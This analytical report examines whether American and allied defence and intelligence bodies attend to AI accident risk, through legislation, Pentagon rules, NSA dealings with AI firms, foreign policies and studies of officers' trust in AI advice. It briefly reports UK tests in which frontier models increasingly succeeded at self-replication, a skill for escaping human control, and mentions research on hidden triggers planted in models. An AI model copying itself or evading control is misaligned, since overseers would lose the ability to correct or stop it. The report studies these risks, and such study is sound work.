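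The committee may well be rushed. It need meet only once every three months, so it might hold three or four meetings before its report is due. Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who could draft an acceptable report but could not settle disagreements between the services. They also note that similar committees have sometimes helped the Pentagon act, for instance on modernising its software, and that this one will continue for eleven months after its report, when it could put its findings into practice.

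By 30 June 2026 there was no public sign that the committee existed. That is weak evidence of neglect, because the Pentagon did not have to announce the committee. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, had asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the plans and was particularly interested in competition with China. The report due on 31 January 2027 will be a better test, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part.

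The assessment team must set standards for performance, testing and documentation, with stricter standards for models whose intended use is riskier. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says it helped keep this requirement in the final act. If the team does its work well, an office like the four that had not identified any operational risks would find it harder to proceed.

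But the assessment method is due almost 18 months after the act became law, while the Pentagon's January strategy sets a goal of using new commercial models within 30 days of their release. The Pentagon may therefore install and replace several generations of AI before anyone assesses one by the new method. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, since Congress could hardly have demanded a careful method within 30 days, but a temporary set of simpler checks would have reduced it.

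The definition of a major system leaves another gap because it relies partly on the number of users, which is a poor guide to how much harm a system can do. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires assessments only for systems that have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions, and it excludes systems used only for research. Maven has thousands of users and would probably qualify. An experimental model that helped 40 officers choose targets would not, even if its mistakes could kill far more people than a fault in a popular office assistant.

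The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of each of the team's milestones, starting with its creation. Congress may therefore know more than the public about the team's progress. The steering committee has no such series of briefings, so members of Congress would have to keep asking about it, as Banks did.

### The president's memorandum and the 2027 act

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI and national security, NSPM-11, that called for both faster adoption of AI and regular review of the rules on autonomous weapons. He ordered Hegseth and the intelligence agencies to revise their buying procedures within 120 days so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. He also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year because AI was changing so fast.

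The memorandum also sets a safety standard. According to an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, AI must perform reliably, hold up outside the conditions its designers expected, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. The government also intends to require such assurance in its contracts, which, unlike a voluntary promise, would give suppliers a financial reason to meet the standard. These measures go further than one would expect from the same administration, given Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment.

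Under President Biden, a civilian standards agency tested advanced models, and companies took part voluntarily. The new approach moves testing into the national security agencies, which know much more about how they will use a model. Its weakness is that the department in a hurry to deploy a model would also judge whether it was ready, with fewer independent testers than before. Safety reviews of American nuclear weapons had a similar problem in the 1980s, when the chairman of the committee reviewing a weapon usually came from the service that wanted it.

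In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and shut it down. The weapon would need a fail-safe mechanism that let people take manual control, and it would have to record how it selected its targets. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

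The most useful part for preventing accidents may be a proposed repository of incidents. According to the Arms Control Association, it would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The near misses at Goldsboro and in the airspace around Washington provided information that a count of disasters would have left out. With a shared record for AI, the army could learn from the navy's near misses before it had an accident of its own. The repository's value would depend heavily on whether crews could report their mistakes without ending their careers.

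The draft sets rules for autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee's Republican majority accepted the rules from a bill by two senior Democrats. This support from both parties suggests that many members of Congress do not see safety and speed as opposites. The draft leaves unclear whether the Deputy Secretary could still waive reviews in an emergency. If that power survived unchanged, the new rules might not apply in the rushed conditions where an accident is most likely.

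The less detailed House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require it to identify who authorises, supervises and can end each use of force by an autonomous system. After Minab, nobody outside the military could tell who should have checked the target, and this requirement would address that problem. An amendment drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would also make preparing the department for artificial general intelligence a continuing duty of the chief AI officer, whereas the steering committee expires at the end of 2027.

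The House passed its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Differences remained, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes sections on deputy directors for the test office and a repository for test and evaluation. Until the act becomes law, the Pentagon can change or waive most of its rules for autonomous weapons on its own.

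Congress is also considering a bipartisan Senate bill that would require new reports on the commercial AI models the Pentagon already uses and create voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports could help with the air force's complaint that it cannot see inside its suppliers' models, but the guidance probably would not, because a company that wants to protect its secrets can ignore it.

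### Money and research

The Pentagon publishes no total for what it spends on making AI safe, and much of the relevant research appears under general headings. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Hegseth expected to save a little over $300 million a year on the test office, about 2 per cent of that amount, so the Pentagon could have kept the old office for a small fraction of what it wanted to spend on autonomy. The comparison is rough, since the office tests all kinds of major weapons.

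Research is the best evidence that the establishment has not ignored the problem. In 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious technology for the Pentagon, started a programme to make AI systems explain their decisions to their users. Another programme, Assured Autonomy, looked for ways to keep checking the safety of machines that learn, including after they enter service. In 2018 DARPA announced a campaign of more than $2 billion for AI research. Reliability was among its aims, but only part of the money was for safety. DARPA's more recent AI Quantified programme seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can and cannot do.

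These projects began when few other governments were paying for such work, and they addressed faults that could cause an accident even without an enemy. They would be hard to explain if defence officials cared only about attacks. DARPA can fund them because its managers have their own budgets and do not have to deliver a weapon on schedule. The same independence also means that DARPA cannot make the managers of weapons programmes use what its researchers discover.

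Much of the other research is about attacks by adversaries. DARPA's GARD programme developed defences against images and signals designed to fool AI systems. TrojAI, a programme from IARPA, the intelligence agencies' equivalent of DARPA, looked for hidden triggers planted in models. The 2026 defence act continued in this direction. According to Lawfare, it called for military AI security standards, which contractors will have to meet, and for National Security Agency guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by other countries.

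This work can also prevent accidents. A model that an enemy cannot easily fool with a strange image is probably also less likely to misread an unusual image that occurs naturally, and a search for planted triggers may turn up accidental faults. But the four offices in the GAO survey would not have learned from security standards what could go wrong with their own systems in ordinary use.

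## What intelligence agencies and other governments say about the same risks

The Pentagon's rules for its own AI reveal little about whether anyone in government is watching for accidents elsewhere, such as in a foreign laboratory or a private company. Intelligence agencies are partly responsible for this, and they publish some of their warnings. Public documents contain declared priorities but not classified plans, so the lack of any mention of a danger is weak evidence that an agency neglects it. Suppose an agency has a 40 per cent chance of publicly mentioning a danger it takes seriously and a 10 per cent chance of mentioning one it neglects. Someone who at first thought seriousness and neglect equally likely, and then found no mention, should still see a 40 per cent chance that the agency takes the danger seriously.

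### The annual threat assessments

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) lists threats "by actor or perpetrator", beginning with drug cartels and terrorists, then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. An accident has no perpetrator, so it has no obvious place in such a list. In the chapter on China, analysts predicted that the Chinese armed forces would use AI to spread fake news and support attacks on networks, but they did not discuss how Chinese military AI might fail.

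The same chapter does discuss one possible accident, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The CIA had concluded that research was a more likely source of the virus than natural infection. A research origin could mean an infection in a laboratory, or one that scientists caught while collecting samples from wild animals. The agencies put American deaths from the pandemic at more than one million. Synthetic opioids would take about 19 years to kill as many people at the rate the agencies gave, 52,000 deaths in twelve months. Yet the assessment opens with opioids and discusses the pandemic on its fourteenth page, as an example of Chinese secrecy. The agencies criticised Beijing for silencing doctors and refusing to cooperate, but did not ask whether a laboratory in another country might have a similar accident.

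The next assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026) went further, adding a chapter on technology. In it, analysts wrote that it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines" and that military and intelligence uses of AI need careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. Only these two of the AI section's fifteen sentences are about control. Most of the others concern competition with China, computer chips and the benefits of AI, and none concerns AI systems that interact with one another in unexpected ways. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) is right that AI is a major theme, but loss of control is a small part of it.

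The 2026 section on biology also mentions accidents briefly. In a passage about other countries' weapons programmes, analysts wrote that advances in biotechnology could lead to new biological threats or to the "unintentional release of pathogens". They also warned that Chinese patrols near islands administered by Japan could lead to war through an accident or miscalculation. The section on cyber threats covers only hostile governments, criminals and activists. It leaves out accidental failures like the one in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world.

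The agencies have a reasonable excuse for leaving out rare accidents, because the assessment is mainly about the next year. A rare accident is much more likely over twenty years, and the agencies included such dangers when they looked that far ahead. *Global Trends 2040* (2021), by the National Intelligence Council, the agencies' centre for long-range analysis, lists "runaway AI" with engineered pandemics and nuclear war among the threats that could damage life on a global scale. The Council thought such events were unlikely and hard to forecast, but that governments could still make themselves more resilient.

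But the agencies apply the one-year limit loosely when the danger comes from an enemy. In 2026 they projected that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They also gave ten sentences to quantum computing, largely because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break current encryption, though they acknowledged that no country has built one and nobody knows when one will. Evidently the assessment can include a speculative technology if an adversary might use it. This is some evidence of the bias towards malice that Danzig complained about, although the agencies' legal task is to report threats to national security, and other parts of the government are responsible for civil emergencies.

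### The 2022 Act

Congress told one of those other departments, Homeland Security, to assess both accidents and attacks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, passed in December 2022 as part of that year's defence act, requires the department's secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess risks that could set back civilisation or cause human extinction. The risks listed include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies, the most direct reference to accidents in any of these American documents.

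RAND researchers carried out the assessment for the department and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* in October 2024. Of the six hazards they assessed, they judged that the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change were rising, while those from asteroids and volcanoes were steady. The Act also requires a plan for protecting civilians in such a catastrophe and an exercise to test it, which would be better evidence of attention than another risk assessment.

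Under the Act, American law covers accidental catastrophe. But the Act gives the lead to civilian emergency managers, who cannot tell a general to delay a weapon or a spy agency to study foreign laboratories. Congress also required a new assessment only every ten years, though AI changes a great deal in that time. The intelligence agencies report on hostile threats every year.

### The National Security Agency and code-breaking

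In 2026 the intelligence agencies had to respond to a danger they had not publicly predicted. Their March assessment warned that quantum computers could break encryption. A few months later, AI companies found weaknesses in some of the same encryption without using a quantum computer.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codemaking and codebreaking agency, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The talks began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

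On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, with any further work going to a small team in close contact with the agency. The newspaper relied on anonymous sources, and neither the NSA nor the companies had yet confirmed the request (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but could not establish whether every company agreed. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and denying that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

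In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) neither confirmed nor denied the request. They wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They supported a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It relies on different mathematics, so the new weaknesses do not affect it.

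Officials differed in public about how serious the danger was. On 2 December the NSA called it a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, in an advisory quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out. British officials also saw no immediate threat. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is a year or two away, since an adversary can store encrypted messages now and read them later.

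If the reports of a request are right, they are good evidence that American security officials don't always want to move as fast as possible. The NSA would have asked American companies to stop work in which the United States was probably ahead, because the results might escape. This concern is close to Danzig's worry about technological leads. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI in June to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners on security grounds. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

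It is much weaker evidence of attention to accidents, because officials feared that a hostile government would steal the discoveries and deliberately use them to read American secrets. No AI system had malfunctioned or escaped anyone's control. The danger was new and unexpected, but the NSA has dealt with espionage since it was founded.

The case was also unusually easy for the NSA. The companies had told it about the danger, so officials did not have to estimate a probability from nothing. The weaknesses threatened the government's own systems as well as everyone else's. The agency also had expert staff and an existing programme for changing encryption, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that one of the programme's deadlines was only a month away. All three of the usual reasons for neglect (misjudgement, harm that falls on others and lack of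 capacity) were therefore weak. A fault in hospital software or a leak from a foreign laboratory would be a harder test.

The NSA might also have wanted to find weaknesses that its targets didn't know about, so that it could break their codes. A small team working closely with the agency would suit that purpose too. The NSA's public advice to change encryption quickly is evidence against this explanation, because an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have kept quiet. But it could still have wanted both to protect American systems and to read foreign ones before their owners changed their encryption.

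Whether a pause would have been wise depends on how easily others could make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that a third, perhaps in China, could do the same. In that case a pause would gain little time and might leave defenders unaware of further weaknesses. But theft would still be quicker than independent discovery, and even a few months would help while organisations replace their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027.

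### Britain and NATO

Britain's nearest equivalent to the American Act is its National Risk Register, in which the government rates civil emergencies by likelihood and impact. The Register is not an intelligence report, so the Act is a fairer comparison than the threat assessments. It has a category for accidents and system failures, such as a civil nuclear accident or a technical failure at a major bank, and the government rates these on the same chart as terrorism and cyberattacks.

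The method even gives slightly more weight to accidents, because British officials estimate the chance of a malicious event over the next two years but of an accident or natural disaster over the next five. If each has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year, an attack has about a 4 per cent chance within two years and falls in the band from 1 to 5 per cent, while an accident has nearly a 10 per cent chance within five years and falls in the next band up. The Register is less helpful on AI. In the 2023 edition the government classed AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that builds up over time, and gave it no accident scenario of its own. It moved chronic risks to a separate publication in 2025.

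Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive on military AI, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to disposal and requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for it. It also applies to software that only advises people, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves out, so a British equivalent of the software used to choose targets in Iran would need a risk assessment. But practice can fall far short of written instructions, as the American audit of ten AI projects showed.

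Britain has also paid for tests of loss of control. The AI Security Institute, part of the science ministry, tests advanced models for skills that would help someone make weapons or attack computer networks, and for skills that would help a model escape human control. The institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models' success rate on tests of self-replication (copying themselves to other computers) had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. It thought at the time that the models would probably not succeed outside a test. The government changed the institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025 and emphasised crime and hostile use, but the tests for loss of control continued.

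NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, deals with unintended behaviour much as the Pentagon's principle of the same name does, so it should not count as independent evidence that thirty governments had each thought hard about accidents. NATO also has little power to check whether its members follow the principles.

### China

Chinese officials and military writers have expressed some of the same worries. In a December 2021 position paper to the United Nations, China called on governments to keep military AI under human control and to improve its safety and reliability. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

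The technical literature is more specific. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts. Many of the experts doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for important military tasks, and described problems with data and testing as well as vulnerability to attack. Some also feared that unreliable systems could escalate a crisis. American engineers have largely the same concerns. The articles suggest that at least some people in China's defence establishment see accidents as a danger to their own side.

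It is hard to know how much influence these writers have. An academic who describes a technical obstacle may be asking for caution or for a larger research budget. China publishes no equivalent of the American audits, so outsiders cannot compare the articles with what its armed forces do. The Communist Party has its own reason to dislike weapons that act unpredictably, since it has always insisted on firm control of the army. That insistence could make commanders careful, or just reluctant to report a failure.

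The American threat assessments would be more useful if they covered this subject. A Chinese drone that misread a signal near Taiwan could start a war that neither government wanted. The analysts who study China's plans for AI are well placed to judge how reliable its systems are. They may do so in classified reports, but the public 2026 assessment mentions accidents between Chinese and Japanese forces without connecting them with AI.

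### The summit in Spain

Governments have also tried to agree on rules for military AI. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty countries later endorsed. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, endorsing countries should test military AI rigorously and have safeguards against failure, including the means to turn off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

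A separate series of summits, REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), began in The Hague the same month. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration of 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

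| Text | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration | 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The two strongest military powers in AI have therefore moved away from these shared statements, but this doesn't show that either has stopped worrying about accidents. The Pentagon's own rules already require human responsibility, risk assessment and thorough testing, which are among the principles in the statements, and President Trump's June memorandum set a similar standard. An administration that dislikes international commitments might refuse to sign even a text it agreed with. China, too, had argued for human control before it declined to endorse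 the Seoul blueprint.

The refusals matter more for cooperation between rivals. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at the summit that governments face a prisoner's dilemma, because they want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while their adversaries stay free. A non-binding text does little to solve this, even for the countries that sign it. The A Coruña declaration encourages signatories to tell one another how they oversee military AI, but only where this is consistent with national security, and each government decides what that excludes.

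## Experiments and surveys with officers and officials

The misjudgement version of the claim depends on how well officials judge risk and whether better information would change their decisions. Policies and audits show neither, only what officials have promised and how far they have kept their promises. Researchers have tested officers and civilian officials on both, though mostly with questions about subjects other than accidents.

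### How well officials judge uncertainty

The largest study is Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty countries between 2015 and 2023, while they attended military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Each official read 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. In most classes more than 90 per cent of the students took part, so the sample was not limited to people interested in statistics.

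The officials made 63,130 judgements, enough to measure their calibration. If they had been well calibrated, the statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true would have been true about 90 per cent of the time. Those statements were true about 57 per cent of the time, while statements they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. When the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

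Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and 1 for a true statement or 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Suppose an official gives each of ten statements a 90 per cent chance, and six of them are true. Each true statement adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the average is 0.33. A colleague who expresses complete uncertainty by saying 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Someone who says 60 per cent every time scores 0.24, which is the best possible score for anyone who gives all ten statements the same probability.

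The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent scored worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50 per cent to everything. The officials had useful knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96 per cent would have improved their scores by being less certain of every answer.

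Their careers had not made them noticeably better at this than other people. Statements that the officials gave a 95 per cent chance were true 62 per cent of the time. The figure was 55 per cent for people Friedman and his colleagues recruited online to take one of the same surveys, and 85 per cent for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, though those volunteers answered different questions.

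The officials also leaned towards believing whatever statement they read. For 280 questions, Friedman showed some officials one version and others its opposite. Half might estimate the chance that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100 per cent, but their sum averaged 110 per cent and exceeded 100 per cent for 244 of the 280 questions.

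This bias could matter for accidents because an intelligence analyst might ask whether an enemy is preparing an attack, while a safety board asks whether a weapon is safe. If both lean towards "yes", the establishment will overestimate the threat and underestimate the risk of an accident, the pattern Danzig complained about. But the bias averaged only about five percentage points per statement, and Friedman did not compare questions about attacks with questions about safety.

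The survey is also a poor guide to careful official work, because the officials answered quickly, with no files to consult, no colleagues to correct them and little reason to try hard. Earlier research on real intelligence forecasts, which Friedman cites, gave mixed results. Canadian analysts who made 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East were underconfident. American intelligence estimates about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. A well-run office can apparently correct its members' intuitions. Friedman's results are more worrying for decisions that officials make in a hurry, or at the top of government, where leaders often rely on intuition. His example is the Bush administration's belief that American forces could easily stabilise Iraq after the 2003 invasion.

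### From general facts to rare accidents

Things that officials called unlikely happened three times as often as they said, but this does not by itself show that officials underestimate accidents. Some of the results do seem to fit that conclusion. When officials said a statement had a "remote chance" of being true, it was true 12 per cent of the time. In the Pentagon's safety standard, a "remote" mishap has a chance of at most one in a thousand.

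But the survey tested general knowledge and short-term forecasts, and a 10 per cent chance is very different from one in a thousand. As a rule of thumb, Friedman suggests treating an outcome that seems unlikely as having a chance closer to 40 per cent than 10 per cent. That is good advice about an unfamiliar fact in world politics, where someone who knows nothing might reasonably start from 50 per cent, but it would be absurd to apply it to whether a particular nuclear weapon will explode by accident this year. An official who is overconfident about facts might underestimate a rare accident, overestimate it after seeing a frightening film, or copy an engineer's figure.

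The Brier score would also be a poor measure of how well officials judge rare accidents. If an accident has a 1 per cent chance of happening and an official says 0.1 per cent, the official is wrong by a factor of ten. Yet the error worsens the expected score by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008, which is too small to detect in a survey of ordinary length. Researchers need a measure that penalises such errors more heavily, or a very large number of cases.

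A better reason to connect the study with accidents is that many accidents begin with a factual mistake of the kind the survey tested. Staff at Dugway were sure that the anthrax spores they shipped were dead, and American planners treated a school in Minab as part of a naval base. When people are overconfident about such facts, the real risk can be much larger than the very small one they calculated. Suppose engineers calculate that a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding in a crash. If there is a 1 per cent chance that they have misunderstood the design, and in that case the real risk is one in a thousand, the total is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million. An official who is sure of the analysis will not see that the risk is about eleven times the calculated figure.

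### The two-minute briefing

Friedman also tested whether officials could score better. At the start of some surveys, he gave a random group of 689 officials a short explanation of how earlier classes had performed, with a graph of their overconfidence and the advice that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Another 643 officials went straight to the questions. Those who received the briefing spent about two minutes reading it and scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the others.

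The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It closed about two-fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25, the score they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to persuade officials, because both officers and civilians accepted unwelcome information about their own judgement and acted on it within minutes.

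Each official took only one survey, so Friedman did not measure whether the effect lasted. The briefing may have taught a skill, or just reminded officials to be careful for the next 15 minutes. He cites two experiments in which longer training worked. In one, six instructional videos improved the judgement of intelligence analysts, and in the other, an hour of online training helped volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. But the officials in his trial gave up nothing by changing their answers. Outside the trial, an official who becomes less sure that a weapon is safe may have to delay it, and the trial cannot show how many would do so.

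General caution might not help with accidents. If a briefing makes officials less certain about everything, they may raise their estimates of the risk of both enemy attacks and accidents, and divide their budgets much as before. To change their priorities, a briefing would have to convince them that they are more wrong about accidents than about attacks, and Friedman's data do not show that.

The study found a quick remedy that few institutions seem to have tried. Analysing a class's answers and giving each student personal feedback took about twenty minutes, yet every class told Friedman that such feedback was new to them. He reports that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting systematic data on the accuracy of their judgements, because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. So officials who rarely stay in a post long enough to see an accident also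 miss the chance to practise judging more common events.

### West Point cadets and a machine's advice

Officers who use decision-support systems also have to judge how far to trust them. If they trust a system too much, they will repeat its mistakes. If they trust it too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion, they will make mistakes that it could have prevented. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested for both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were under 26 and had attended university.

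Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds under time pressure. In most rounds, they gave a first answer and then received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The advice came from either an AI system or a human analyst, and the instructions described the source as extensively tested or still undergoing tests. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

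| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, as a share of rounds where the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of the easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
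| Changed their answer when the source was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when tests were still under way | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed bad advice from the AI less than half as often as the public did. The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones because the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. The last two rows are probably the best evidence for this. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested source, while testing made almost no difference to the public. Whether the source was a machine or a person mattered little to the cadets.

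However, the public may have followed the AI because they were bad at recognising aircraft, not because they trusted machines too much. There were only two possible answers, so their 52 per cent in practice was barely better than chance. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to accept advice from almost any competent source, but someone who is right 77 per cent of the time should change an answer only if the adviser is right more often than that. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

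The figures for ignoring correct advice are even harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. If 236 cadets each did five of the easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, the AI would have advised them in about 524 rounds and contradicted them in about half of those. The published count is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with cadets who were already right and had nothing to change. The 44 per cent therefore probably does not measure distrust of accurate machines, although such distrust is a real danger, as when the crew of the Vincennes overrode a computer that had correctly identified an airliner.

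The experiment also cannot show why the cadets did better. They receive training in military decisions and AI, but they also knew more about AI than the public did and were more often men. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in May 2025. Only 45 per cent of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, which earned a tiny amount of course credit. A 22-year-old cadet taking a survey may also behave differently from a tired major during a war. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference, and suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and older officers.

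The experiment tested whether people follow bad advice. Its most important omission is that it did not test whether people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm. Before the Minab strike, for example, some staff had apparently expected Maven to flag old information. A cadet who rejects wrong answers might still assume that a computer has found nothing wrong if it gives no warning.

### Israeli personnel and serving American officers

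An Israeli experiment used more experienced participants and a more realistic task. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the information behind the recommendation.

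This is evidence against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But soldiers can distrust a computer without checking the target. The participants may have been too ready to believe a human analyst, who can also rely on an old database. The extra detail removed the difference between human and machine advice, but that doesn't necessarily make either decision more accurate.

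Soldiers may also be more careful in an experiment than in a war. A reader on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a passage from the paper that mentions reports of Israeli operators in Gaza approving some of the Lavender system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty decisions were probably wrong. Shereshevsky, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), warns against relying on a single study. He is more worried about the number of targets such systems can generate, because an army that carefully approves fifty lawful targets a day may still cause far more destruction than one that finds a hundred in a year.

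Surveys also suggest that serving American officers are cautious about AI. Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed students there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. He asked each officer to rate several imaginary AI systems for use in a large war, and varied the systems' features at random to estimate how much each feature affected trust (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko, 2026).

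On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower for systems that caused the most civilian deaths than for those that killed at most two civilians. International regulation raised trust by about 0.1, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

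These answers are mild evidence against the cost version of the claim, which predicts that officers will care less about harm to outsiders. Civilian deaths affected trust more than the number of soldiers saved did. But officers give up nothing by expressing concern in a survey, and not every officer gave civilians priority. One was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Lushenko also told the officers how many people would die, whereas nobody knows this before a real accident.

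Lushenko's sample was small, at nearly 100 usable responses, and not chosen to represent the armed forces as a whole. He later gave the same survey to nearly 500 cadets in the university programme that trains future officers. He wrote for the Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the officers did and were more willing to accept inaccurate systems that contributed most to the mission. This is less reassuring than the West Point result, though that experiment measured behaviour rather than stated attitudes. In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a discussion with Lushenko, the philosopher Rob Sparrow warned against assuming that people who have grown up with a technology understand it. They may be so used to it that they no longer notice its faults.

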